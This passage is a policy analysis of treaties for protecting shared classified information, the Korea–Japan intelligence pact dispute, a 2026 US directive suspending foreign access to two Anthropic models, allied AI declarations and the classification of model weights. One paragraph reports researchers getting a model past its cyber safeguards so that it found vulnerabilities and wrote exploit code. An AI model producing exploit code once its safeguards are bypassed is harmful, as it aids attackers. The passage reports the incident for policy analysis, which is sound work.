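Inspectors also can't see what happens between visits. In 2016 hackers stole classified documents from Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, which built warships for the Korean navy. The secrets were Korea's own, so its government had every reason to protect them, and its inspectors could easily reach the company. The theft shows that an honest home state with full legal powers can vouch for a company and still be wrong, though it doesn't show that foreign inspectors would have done better.

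The originating state has few ways to test the assurance. Evaluation visits need both states' consent, and no article of the Canada–Korea agreement entitles Canada to Korea's inspection reports. If Korea has cleared fifty companies and Canada has heard of no leaks, that may mean either that the Korean system is excellent or that leaks have gone unnoticed.

The arguments for the home state are strong reasons to let it carry out the inspections, but much weaker reasons for it to send back only a level and an expiry date. Korea could inspect Saebom with all its legal powers and still tell Canada when it last visited, which serious faults remained and whether the company had lost anything in the past few years. Korea could classify the report to address the main objection, that it would be a guide for thieves, since the agreement already obliges Canada to protect classified information that Korea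 sends it. The two states could make these reports an additional security requirement under Article 5(2), or write them into the security instruction for a large project. Korea would have to agree, and would probably want the same reports about Canadian companies in return.

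## How would a state learn that its trust was misplaced, and what could it do?

If Korea wrongly assures Canada that a contractor is secure, Canada may not find out for years. Canada can check Korea's security before sharing anything, visit while the agreement is in force, or wait for Korea to report a leak, but all three depend on Korea's cooperation.

### Checks before sharing

The clearest public account of an advance check is American. The US National Disclosure Policy governs which classified military information officials may give to other governments. A classified annex sets the highest level that each country may receive in each category of information, but officials still decide case by case. According to DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a Pentagon textbook, five conditions must hold:

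1. Sharing the information fits US foreign policy and national security aims.
2. A leak would not put the US position in military technology or operations at unreasonable risk.
3. The other government will give the information substantially the same protection as the United States does.
4. The United States gets a benefit worth at least as much as the information.
5. Officials share only what the purpose requires.

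The third condition is the originator's standard, which may explain why the American agreements with Britain and Japan contain it, since officials would struggle to approve a disclosure to a government that refused to promise it. The second condition requires officials to consider what would happen if the promise failed.

Officials judge the third condition by the partner's intent and capability. They infer intent partly from the partner's willingness to negotiate a general security of information agreement. This is weak evidence, because a careless government can sign one just as easily.

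The United States uses security surveys to judge capability. The National Disclosure Policy Committee, which includes the State Department, the Pentagon and the armed services, sends a team to the foreign government and its defence companies. The team reviews how the country vets people, controls documents, supervises contractors and guards buildings. It also asks the local US embassy for its views.

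*Defense Trade* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), adds that surveys cover the country's laws as well as its procedures. The survey team checks that the government gives access only to cleared people, reports leaks promptly and agrees not to pass American secrets to anyone else.

A satisfactory survey can lead to an agreement, and the United States has concluded agreements with about 72 countries, according to DSCU. A survey can also change the level of information a country may receive. The process can be slow. The United States and the Philippines signed their agreement in November 2024 after two years of preparation (Robertson 2024, *US signs long-sought intelligence sharing deal with the Philippines*).

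A country without a general agreement can still receive classified American information. Under the Pentagon's manual for arms sales, DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, the two governments can put the security terms in an agreement about a single weapon or project, but they must do so before American officials discuss the classified details with the buyer.

### How reliable are the surveys?

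The best public figures are more than twenty years old. The committee aimed to survey each country every five years. GAO looked at countries for which the United States had approved exceptions to its disclosure policy between 1997 and 2002, for example to share information above the country's usual level. It checked the age of the committee's surveys and of the CIA's assessments of the risk of sharing secrets with each country:

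| Type of check | Less than five years old | Older | Never completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security survey | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| CIA risk assessment | 22% | 66% | 12% |

More than half of the up-to-date surveys would be more than five years old by the end of 2003. One employee scheduled all the visits alongside other work, and committee members volunteered to carry them out when they had time. Some foreign governments didn't cooperate, and unrest delayed other visits.

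Officials sometimes granted exceptions to share information without a survey because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The committee's annual report also listed disclosures to recipients that the United States knew could not protect the information to a comparable standard. These decisions may have been sensible in a crisis, but they mean that receiving American secrets doesn't prove an ally's security is good.

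Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. In one case, a US intelligence agency found that a country asking for an advanced weapon could not protect American military secrets, but the agency didn't tell the committee during the review. Committee officials said such cases were not typical.

The Pentagon objected that GAO had given a misleading picture of the information available to the committee, and said that it already had a schedule for surveys. Some gaps were defensible, since a country that asks for one sensitive weapon in twenty years may not justify a survey every five years.

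It is hard to tell whether things have improved, because GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) gives no new figures on how many surveys are out of date. It describes a system under strain, in which about 7,000 arms sales a year need a review and the US Navy alone was an estimated 126 staff short for this work. Officials completed some urgent reviews for Ukraine within hours, which can't have left time for a new survey. However, the Pentagon had finished 26 of its 33 planned reforms by May 2026.

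The Pentagon's 2024 review of the system is not public, and neither is the directive that implements the disclosure policy. There are good reasons to keep the survey reports secret, since they would reveal where an ally's security is weak. But the secrecy prevents anyone outside government from checking whether surveys predict which countries will leak.

The survey team may also feel pressure to be generous. According to DTSA's *Secretariats for the National Disclosure Policy Committee*, an archived Pentagon page from 2016, the same office led both the evaluation of foreign security programmes and the negotiation of security agreements. Its negotiators would have known which weaknesses to raise, but a poor survey could have delayed a treaty the office was trying to conclude.

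The policy may soon need to cover different kinds of secrets. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086*, part of the annual US defence act, calls for recommendations on updating the policy for emerging technologies such as AI.

### Visits while the agreement is in force

A survey describes a country's security at one moment. Budgets, staff and computer networks change afterwards, so the originating state needs a way to check it again.

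Canada's agreements with Korea and Japan allow visits only by mutual consent, so Canada cannot inspect a factory unannounced under either. Article 13 of the agreement with Korea lets the two states "jointly decide" to visit each other and evaluate how well the security rules work, including the rules for contractors. They must also agree on the timing, location and frequency of visits. Article 21 of the agreement with Japan lets security officials visit to discuss their procedures and watch them in use.

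A planned visit can still reveal a lot, because a contractor with a week's notice can hide small lapses but can't easily install a new alarm system or retrain its staff. A refusal can also be informative. If Korea postponed three visits in a row, Canada might reasonably send it only less sensitive files until it agreed to a visit.

States have good reason to insist on notice before an inspection. A Korean vault may hold Canadian secrets next to American and Japanese ones, which Korea has promised not to show to third countries. If Canadian inspectors arrived without warning, Korea could break one treaty by cooperating under another. With notice, its officials can move the American and Japanese files first.

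Canada can also learn about security lapses less formally, through routine visits. Article 14 of the Korean agreement lets the two states approve recurring visits for named people who work on a classified contract. A Canadian engineer who goes to the Changwon plant every month to check the radar housings may notice that visitors no longer sign in. She probably sees more ordinary working days there than an inspector would, although inspecting security isn't her job.

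Japan must keep a record of the Canadian classified information it receives electronically, and Canada can request a copy. Canada could then compare the copy with its own list of what it sent. A missing entry would suggest that Japan had lost track of a file, though a complete record wouldn't show who had read the files.

Arms sales can give the seller stronger rights. The United States monitors some of the weapons it sells, by methods that range from calling a foreign official to sending American staff to inspect the weapons. Before a sale of sensitive technology, the Pentagon asks whether the buyer will agree to a monitoring plan. Inspection would work less well for information, because an inspector can count missiles in a bunker more reliably than copies of a file.

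### When a secret leaks

Suppose a Saebom engineer in Changwon loses a laptop that holds Northlake's radar drawings. Saebom must promptly tell the Korean authority. Under Article 16 of the Canada–Korea agreement, Korea must then inform Canada immediately, open an investigation, send Canada the result and explain what it has done to prevent another loss.

Korea's duty to report begins when it becomes aware of a possible loss or compromise, even if it has no proof that anyone has read the drawings. The treaty's definition of compromise includes unauthorised use, changes and destruction as well as disclosure. If Saebom used the drawings to design its own product, Korea would have to report it even if the drawings never left the plant.

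A prompt report is much more useful than one that arrives two years later, because Canada can sometimes limit the damage. It may be able to change a radar's operating frequencies, warn the navy that uses it or stop the next delivery of drawings.

The treaty with Japan follows a similar pattern:

| Matter | Canada–Korea | Canada–Japan |
|---|---|---|
| When the originating state hears | "Immediately" | "Promptly and fully" |
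| Who investigates | The receiving state | The receiving state |
| Originating state's role | Helps if the receiving state asks | No clause |
| Final report | The result, and the steps taken to prevent a recurrence | The same, with details and in writing |
| Deadline for the investigation | None | None |
| Disputes | Mutual consultation | "Solely through consultation" |

Under both treaties, the state that lost the secret investigates the loss. It has the legal powers to search an office or question an employee, so there may be no practical alternative. But the investigators may work for the same ministry that approved the contractor, and an honest report could embarrass their colleagues. Neither treaty gives Canada a right to interview witnesses, examine the laptop's access logs or see the evidence behind the conclusion.

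A government may also be tempted not to report. If Korea finds the laptop under a car seat after two days, officials could persuade themselves that there was never a real possibility of compromise. Canada would probably never know. But if Canadian intelligence services later found the drawings in a foreign capital, Korea would have to explain both the leak and why it hadn't reported the loss.

These reports are normally secret, so outsiders can't conclude from a lack of public reports that two states have had no leaks.

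### The intrusions into Japan's defence networks

The loss clauses are written as if the receiving state will be the first to discover a leak, but in at least one serious case an ally seems to have discovered it first.

The Washington Post reported in August 2023 that hackers from China's military had broken into Japan's classified defence networks. The US National Security Agency discovered the intrusion in autumn 2020. Its head, General Paul Nakasone, flew to Tokyo with Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, to warn the Japanese government. According to the newspaper, the hackers had deep and persistent access and were looking for military plans, capabilities and weaknesses.

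Japan took steps to secure the networks, but American officials concluded in 2021 that these were not enough. That November another senior White House official, Anne Neuberger, went to Tokyo. The United States had offered to send specialists to help remove the hackers, but Japan was uncomfortable having another country's military on its networks. The two governments settled on a compromise in which Japanese companies would look for weaknesses and American specialists would review the findings.

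The United States also warned Japan that poor network security could slow information sharing, though there is no public evidence that it stopped sharing with Japan. Japan planned to spend much more on cyber defence and to expand its military cyber force to about 4,000 people. When the story appeared, the Japanese government said it could not confirm that any secrets had leaked.

The newspaper relied largely on unnamed current and former officials, so its account is less certain than a published investigation would be. It isn't clear whether the hackers took American secrets, or whether Japan sent the United States a formal report under their 2007 agreement. Still, the case suggests that a partner's own monitoring can miss a major intrusion, and that the partner may be slow to fix the problem even after an ally warns it.

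It also shows how much depends on the originating state's intelligence services. The United States could apparently see what hackers were doing inside an ally's networks, but few other countries could. If Canada did receive such a warning about Japan, it could at least use Article 18 of their agreement, which requires Japan to investigate whenever there are grounds for suspecting a compromise, no matter which country first suspects it.

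### Disputes without a judge

If Canada thinks Korea's investigation was a whitewash, it can ask for consultations, and ask again if they fail. The Korean agreement refers all disputes to consultations, and the Japanese one allows no other route. Neither treaty provides for a court, an arbitrator, a fine or compensation.

States probably prefer this because a judge would need to see the secrets, or at least learn what they were and how they leaked, so a hearing could do more harm than the original loss. Compensation would also be hard to calculate, for example when an enemy may or may not have learned to jam a radar.

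Canada's main remedy is to stop sharing. It can do this the same day, without ending the treaty or proving a breach, because it never had a duty to share. Under the Korean agreement, it can also ask for its files back.

### Why the threat to stop sharing can work

The threat depends on what the receiving state still hopes to get. Let c be what Korea saves in a year by guarding Canadian secrets carelessly, and p the chance that Canada finds out that year and stops sharing. Let F be the value to Korea of everything Canada would otherwise have sent in later years. Careful protection is the better choice for Korea if:

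p × F > c

In an invented example, a year of carelessness saves Korea 20, but if it is discovered, Korea loses a future exchange worth 800. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the average loss is 80, so Korea does better by being careful. If the chance is 1%, the average loss is 8, so Korea does better by being careless. The break-even point is 2.5%.

Surveys, visits and leak reports therefore matter even when they find nothing, because they raise p. Regular sharing raises F. If Canada plans to send repair data this year, a software update next year and the design of a better radar later, Korea has a lot to lose. If Canada has already sent everything of value, F is zero and the threat to stop sharing would not deter Korea. This would be a problem for model weights, because a single delivery can hand over most of their value.

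Sending secrets in stages also limits Canada's losses, since a leak in the first year exposes only what Korea has received by then. The United States takes similar precautions when it sells weapons. It may sell a less capable version, withhold details of how a system works, or time a delivery so that its own forces get something better first. GAO pointed out in 2003 that timing the delivery fails if the better weapon is late, as new weapons often are.

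The calculation leaves out some reasons for Korea to be careful, such as protecting its own secrets, which it keeps in the same safes. It also leaves out how other allies might react. If Japan heard that Korea had lost Canadian drawings, it might send Korea less classified information too, so Korea would lose more from the leak.

The threat is weaker if the receiving state can get what it needs elsewhere. GAO made this point about spare parts. The United States can refuse to supply them to a former ally, but the refusal achieves little if another seller has the same parts.

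Stopping also hurts the state that does it. If Canada stops sending drawings to Changwon, Northlake has no radar housings and the Canadian navy may have to wait for its ships. Korea knows this and may doubt that Canada would stop. A smaller step is often more believable. Canada could stop using one contractor, restrict a file to one building or share nothing above CONFIDENTIAL until Korea has fixed the fault.

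### South Korea's decision to leave its agreement with Japan

A state can also threaten to end an agreement for reasons that have little to do with how well its partner guards secrets, as South Korea did with Japan in 2019.

The two countries signed the agreement on 23 November 2016, and it was controversial from the start. Soon afterwards, Sangbo Park noted in a piece for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, that an earlier attempt had collapsed in 2012 after protests from the opposition and the public. In a Gallup Korea poll, close to 60% of South Koreans opposed the new agreement and about 30% approved. Park warned that the next president might have to choose between keeping it and giving in to public opinion.

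The crisis began over a different matter, when South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to pay for forced labour during the Second World War. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of chemicals that Korean companies needed to make semiconductors and displays. In August it removed South Korea from a list of trusted trading partners, citing security concerns and a loss of trust.

On 22 August South Korea announced that it would end the agreement, according to Shephard Media's *South Korea to scrap military intel-sharing pact with Japan*. Kim You-geun, a South Korean national security official, said that Japan had given no "concrete evidence" for its security concerns and had caused "fundamental changes" in defence cooperation. Japan protested and summoned the South Korean ambassador. South Korea did not cite a leak or any other mishandling of its secrets by Japan as a reason for ending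 the agreement.

The decision had some logic, since South Koreans could fairly ask why they should trust Japan with military secrets if Japan claimed it couldn't trust South Korea with sensitive goods. But South Korea could have stopped sharing without announcing it. By giving formal notice, it used a quiet arrangement between security officials to apply pressure publicly.

After strong American pressure, South Korea suspended its notice on 22 November, a few hours before the agreement was due to lapse, but kept the right to end it later. Japan agreed to talks on export controls but did not lift its restrictions at the time. The agreement stayed in force throughout, and South Korea formally withdrew the notice in March 2023, under President Yoon Suk Yeol.

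The annual renewal date probably made the dispute worse, because it gave both governments a deadline and drew public attention. Canada's agreement with Japan has the same weakness, but Canada's agreement with South Korea has no annual deadline. An originating state should plan for a partner to leave the agreement over a trade dispute or a court case, even if that partner has never lost a file.

The outcome was also fairly reassuring. Both countries' reasons for keeping the agreement, including North Korea's missiles and their own alliances with the United States, outlasted the quarrel. In June 2026 a Japanese defence minister went to Seoul for talks for the first time in 11 years, according to Park Ji-won's *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (2026).

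In 2016, Sangbo Park thought a progressive South Korean government would be very unlikely to make any agreement with Japan. Ten years later, a progressive government was in power and the two countries were still training together. *The Quiet Progress of Military Cooperation between South Korea and Japan*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute, reports that their September 2026 exercise with the United States went ahead as planned. Two weeks before its scheduled start, South Korean politicians had been arguing about property linked to people who collaborated with Japanese colonial rule.

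## What have allied states already agreed about frontier AI models?

Since December 2025 the United States and its partners have signed two declarations on AI supply chains, and security ministers from five countries have issued a communiqué that covers frontier models. None of these documents is known to oblige a state to protect another state's model weights. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two American models, which showed allied governments how little they could count on access to US models.

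### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations that do defensive cybersecurity work. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

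On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the directive was an export control, which required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models, and that the department counted a foreigner's use of them as an export.

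The department acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Allied governments were badly placed to judge it because the US government had not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

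The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address, for example, doesn't show whether a user is American. The company therefore shut down both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed to use them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts both models down |
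| 26 June | The department lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopens Fable 5 to users worldwide |

Accounts of the episode differ on the dates. Mayer Brown says the second letter came one week after the first, but it dates the letters 12 and 26 June, which are two weeks apart, and Wingrove and Metz also describe a two-week gap. The episode ended in three steps, so its end is easy to misdate. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, and Anthropic both say the controls began on 12 June and ended on 30 June, 18 days later.

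### Who counted as a trusted partner

The letter of 26 June exempted the listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the ban on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic described the approved partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

This was a strange result for an allied government, because a Japanese engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again while an equally skilled engineer at a Japanese ministry could not. The agreement between Canada and South Korea also lets some foreigners see secrets without a separate request, but only after one of the two states has cleared them. Mayer Brown's account of the letter mentions no clearance for the partners' foreign staff, so the American government was in effect relying on its trust in their employers.

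Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped Anthropic look for holes in Fable 5's safeguards before the release. But under the directive, any of its staff who were foreign nationals lost access along with everyone else. A company can't promise an ally anything that its own government may forbid, so Anthropic could not have guaranteed the institute's access.

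After the controls were lifted on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when Glasswing's international members could have Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the company had earlier planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit. OpenAI also restricted a model at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to selected partners whom the government had approved.

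### Using a model and holding its weights

The June dispute was about the use of a model. Customers send questions to computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control, and those computers run the model and return the answers. Because the weights stay on those computers, Anthropic could cut off access worldwide in an evening. If a ministry in Tokyo had held a copy of the weights on its own machines, the US government could have told it to stop using them, but Anthropic would have had no way to cut off its access.

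American export law has usually treated the two cases differently. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

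In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued export controls that covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce them. It was still not enforcing them in June 2026, when it was enforcing a disputed directive on the use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also banned transfers, which would presumably have stopped Anthropic from sending either model's weights abroad.

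The two matters overlap for employees. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading of the directive, a company could need a licence for foreign staff who build or maintain its AI systems. Some of those staff may have access to the weights, which no ordinary customer has. A government worried about theft therefore has more reason to vet a few hundred engineers than to check the passports of millions of users. Vetting the engineers is also much easier, because a data centre's operator can list everyone allowed near its copy of the weights, whereas Anthropic couldn't identify its customers' nationalities in one evening.

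The episode probably made allied states more interested in holding their own copies of model weights, and the United States less willing to share them. An ally that has lost a model overnight has a reason to want a copy that nobody can switch off from abroad. The US government has seen how quickly it can end access, and sharing the weights would mean giving up that power.

A general security of information agreement would not have helped the allies in June. Britain and Japan both have one with the United States, but Fable 5 was not classified, and such agreements create no duty to share anyway. An ally that had already received a classified model under one would at least have kept that version until the United States asked for it back. An ally that feared a repeat of June would therefore prefer an agreement like Canada's with Japan, which has no recall clause. The United States would presumably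 insist on a recall clause like the one in Canada's agreement with Korea.

### How the allies responded

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were down. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the summit, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

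After the controls ended, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, and that it could use an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. He also said that European legislation was not up for negotiation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, was more direct about what partners want. He argued that they should help design the controls, so that all apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

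Sharaf's argument resembles the bargain in a general security of information agreement, where the receiving state accepts duties and has a say in writing them. In June, the allies had no say, and the US government gave them no duties because there was nothing on their territory to guard.

### Pax Silica and its first declaration

Some of these governments had already signed a text about access to AI. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities, according to the American think tank ITIF (2026).

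The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists "frontier foundation models" among the parts of the supply chain on which the signatories encourage joint work. It doesn't mention model weights. In its most relevant sentence, the signatories pledge that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. Most of the other sentences begin with verbs such as "recognize", "believe" and "support", which express attitudes and don't require action. *Pax Silica*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent.

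The June cut-off shows that the pledge on access gives signatories little protection in a dispute. Six months after signing it, the United States barred the citizens of the other six original signatories from two of its best models. Those states could hardly call this a breach, because a government that has promised only to "endeavor" can reply that it tried and that national security came first. The declaration also doesn't define a trusted partner. When the Commerce Department used the same phrase two weeks into the cut-off, the partners it approved were American.

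The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June, when Europeans still couldn't use either model. The initiative deals mainly with chips, minerals and investment, which Europe has reasons to want whatever happens to one company's models. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere gains if he is right, because it sells to governments that want an alternative to the American companies.

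### The ministers' communiqué and the San Francisco Declaration

The Five Eyes countries are closer security partners than the members of Pax Silica, and they have discussed AI several times. On 22 June, ten days into the cut-off, their cyber security agencies issued a joint statement on the cyber risks of AI (Digital Policy Alert, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks*). Their home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and published a communiqué (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*).

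The communiqué has three paragraphs on AI and national security. The ministers discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, but didn't publish a list. They also compared lessons from tabletop crisis exercises. Their firmest commitment is to work more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models". The communiqué came two months after the cut-off, so that phrase may reflect some lobbying by the other four countries, but the ministers didn't specify who would get access or how soon.

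The San Francisco Declaration comes closest to addressing weights. Ten countries signed it at a Pax Silica meeting on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reported the next day that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to join within about a week. Canada, whose treaties with Japan and South Korea are good models for protecting secrets, was in neither group.

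The fullest account is in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), a news agency report based on a US State Department release. The signatories agreed that two kinds of asset need protection. The first is sensitive technology, which includes software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems.

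Neither definition, as reported, mentions model weights. Weights would probably still count as sensitive technology, because they are software of a kind and a hostile state could gain a great deal by stealing them. A data centre that held them might count as infrastructure. But the published accounts mention no requirements that would follow, such as a minimum standard of protection, a named authority or a deadline for reporting a theft. The signatories would keep applying their own national policies, and they called for stronger enforcement of them.

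| Text | On access to technology | On protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Signatories "will endeavor" to give it to trusted partners | They "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their own policies |
| Five Country Ministerial, August 2026 | Ministers commit to work with industry, including on timely access to frontier models | They discuss which models may need more scrutiny |
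| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Signatories stress mutually beneficial access | They adopt shared definitions and propose working groups |

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the San Francisco text as political cooperation, without the legal obligations of a treaty. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the text does not specify how the signatories will carry out their commitments. American funding connected to Pax Silica also seems to be aimed at physical goods. The State Department has said it intends to put $250 million into minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, and up to $50 million into a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama.

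The five proposed working groups are more promising. One would deal with the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the US government's term for the most advanced AI. If the ten governments want common rules for guarding weights, that group would be an obvious place to draft them. Its task would be harder than writing Canada's treaty with Korea, because two states can adjust a treaty to how far they trust each other, while rules for ten must also suit pairs of countries that may barely share secrets. The group might do better to write a template that any two members could adapt and sign.

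### Proposals for firmer rules

Most proposals prompted by the June episode concern access. The G7's trusted-partner scheme is the most ambitious because it would make access a status that a country could hold, rather than a favour from the Commerce Department. Its value would depend largely on whether a country could lose that status overnight.

RUSI wants shared standards for who gets access to a model, how and when. Companies and governments already sort users into tiers, and RUSI asks who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what someone denied access can do about it. It contrasts two existing approaches. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model for testing under a published law. The American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government preview of new models, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified. Even an ally that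 dislikes the European system can plan around it more easily than around the American one.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a general control once it has identified which technical features of a model concern it. Developers and the allied governments that depend on their models would then know in advance which models the control covers.

Anthropic's own proposal is narrower. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards. The scale has four parts:

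- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that technique would score low on the first part, because other models could do the same things. A government that had accepted the scale would have found it harder to justify a worldwide ban. But the companies that made the scale lose money when a government withdraws their models, so governments would need to test the scale themselves before relying on it.

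All of these ideas could make access more predictable, but they would do little for the security of weights, because a state that only uses a model through a company's servers has no weights to protect. An agreement on weights would need many of the provisions in the treaties with Korea and Japan, including inspections of the building where the weights are kept and a contact for reporting thefts.

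### Objections from China and from advocates of independence

China objects to the whole approach. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. The newspaper had made its case a day earlier in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

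The charge of exclusiveness is fair. The declaration doesn't name China, but its concerns about economic coercion and illicit technology transfers are plainly aimed at China more than at anyone else. "Blockade" is too strong a word, because the declaration bans no trade. The complaint would apply better to a binding agreement on weights, which would presumably include a third-party rule, though few people would expect a state to share its secrets with a rival.

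The other objection comes from allies, who may prefer to build their own models or use ones whose weights anyone can download if the United States can withdraw access to a model overnight. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and that the European Commission has proposed measures to build up Europe's own AI tools and computing. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring full independence, but expects American restrictions to encourage them.

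Microsoft has tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services in Europe. The promise has some value, but a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic had to comply with the June directive within hours.

Downloadable models remove the problem of guarding weights because the weights are no longer secret. However, the user may have to accept a less capable model, and the developer may be in a country the user trusts even less than the United States. A sovereign model's weights would still need guarding. If Britain built a frontier model and wanted to run it in a Japanese data centre or let the Australian government hold a copy, the British government would have to worry about foreign guards and engineers. It would need Japan and Australia to make the kind of promise that nobody has yet asked Britain to make about American weights.

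## Could states classify model weights and name authorities to guard them?

The wording of Canada's treaties with Korea and Japan does not exclude model weights. The Korean treaty, published in the Canada Treaty Series, includes unfinished work, so it could cover a half-trained model. But both treaties apply only to files that one of the two governments has classified. The Korean treaty is also limited to military or defence information, so it may not cover a general-purpose model used mostly to write software for businesses.

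Neither definition mentions ownership. If Korean law allowed the government to classify a private company's weights as Grade II, and Korea sent them to Canada, Canada would have to guard them as SECRET. So the main obstacle is each state's own law on what it may classify.

### When can the US government classify what a company made?

American officials classify most secrets under an executive order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). It sets four conditions:

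1. An official with the authority to classify information makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information or controls it, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official can identify or describe the damage that a leak could be expected to cause.

The weights of a model that is very good at breaking into computers could easily meet the first, third and fourth conditions. They would normally fail the second, because a company trained the model on its own account. The government might argue that it controls any copy it holds for testing, but classifying that copy would achieve little while the company kept an identical file under its own rules.

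The Atomic Energy Act is an exception to the ownership condition. It makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone creates it, even if a student works it out from library books. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the rule might cover model weights if the public could retrieve such information from them. They cite a 1979 case in which a court temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author had worked from public sources. The rule covers only nuclear information, so it wouldn't help protect a model whose main danger is hacking.

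A second exception is the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, which lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret even if the government has no property interest in it. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it if the national interest still requires secrecy. The inventor can claim compensation. But the power applies only to inventions in patent applications, and an AI company has little reason to describe its weights in one, since it protects their value by keeping them secret.

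Congress could pass a law authorizing an agency to classify AI research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find that no US agency has standing authority to do so, and that courts would probably want Congress to grant it explicitly. They consider the Defense Production Act a weak substitute because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of critical goods.

A law limited to weights would probably survive a free-speech challenge more easily than one that also covered research. Mark and Scher compare weights to compiled computer code, which instructs a machine rather than communicating ideas between people. To restrict research papers, which do communicate ideas, the government would have to show that publishing them posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. These are predictions, because the law on software and speech is unsettled.

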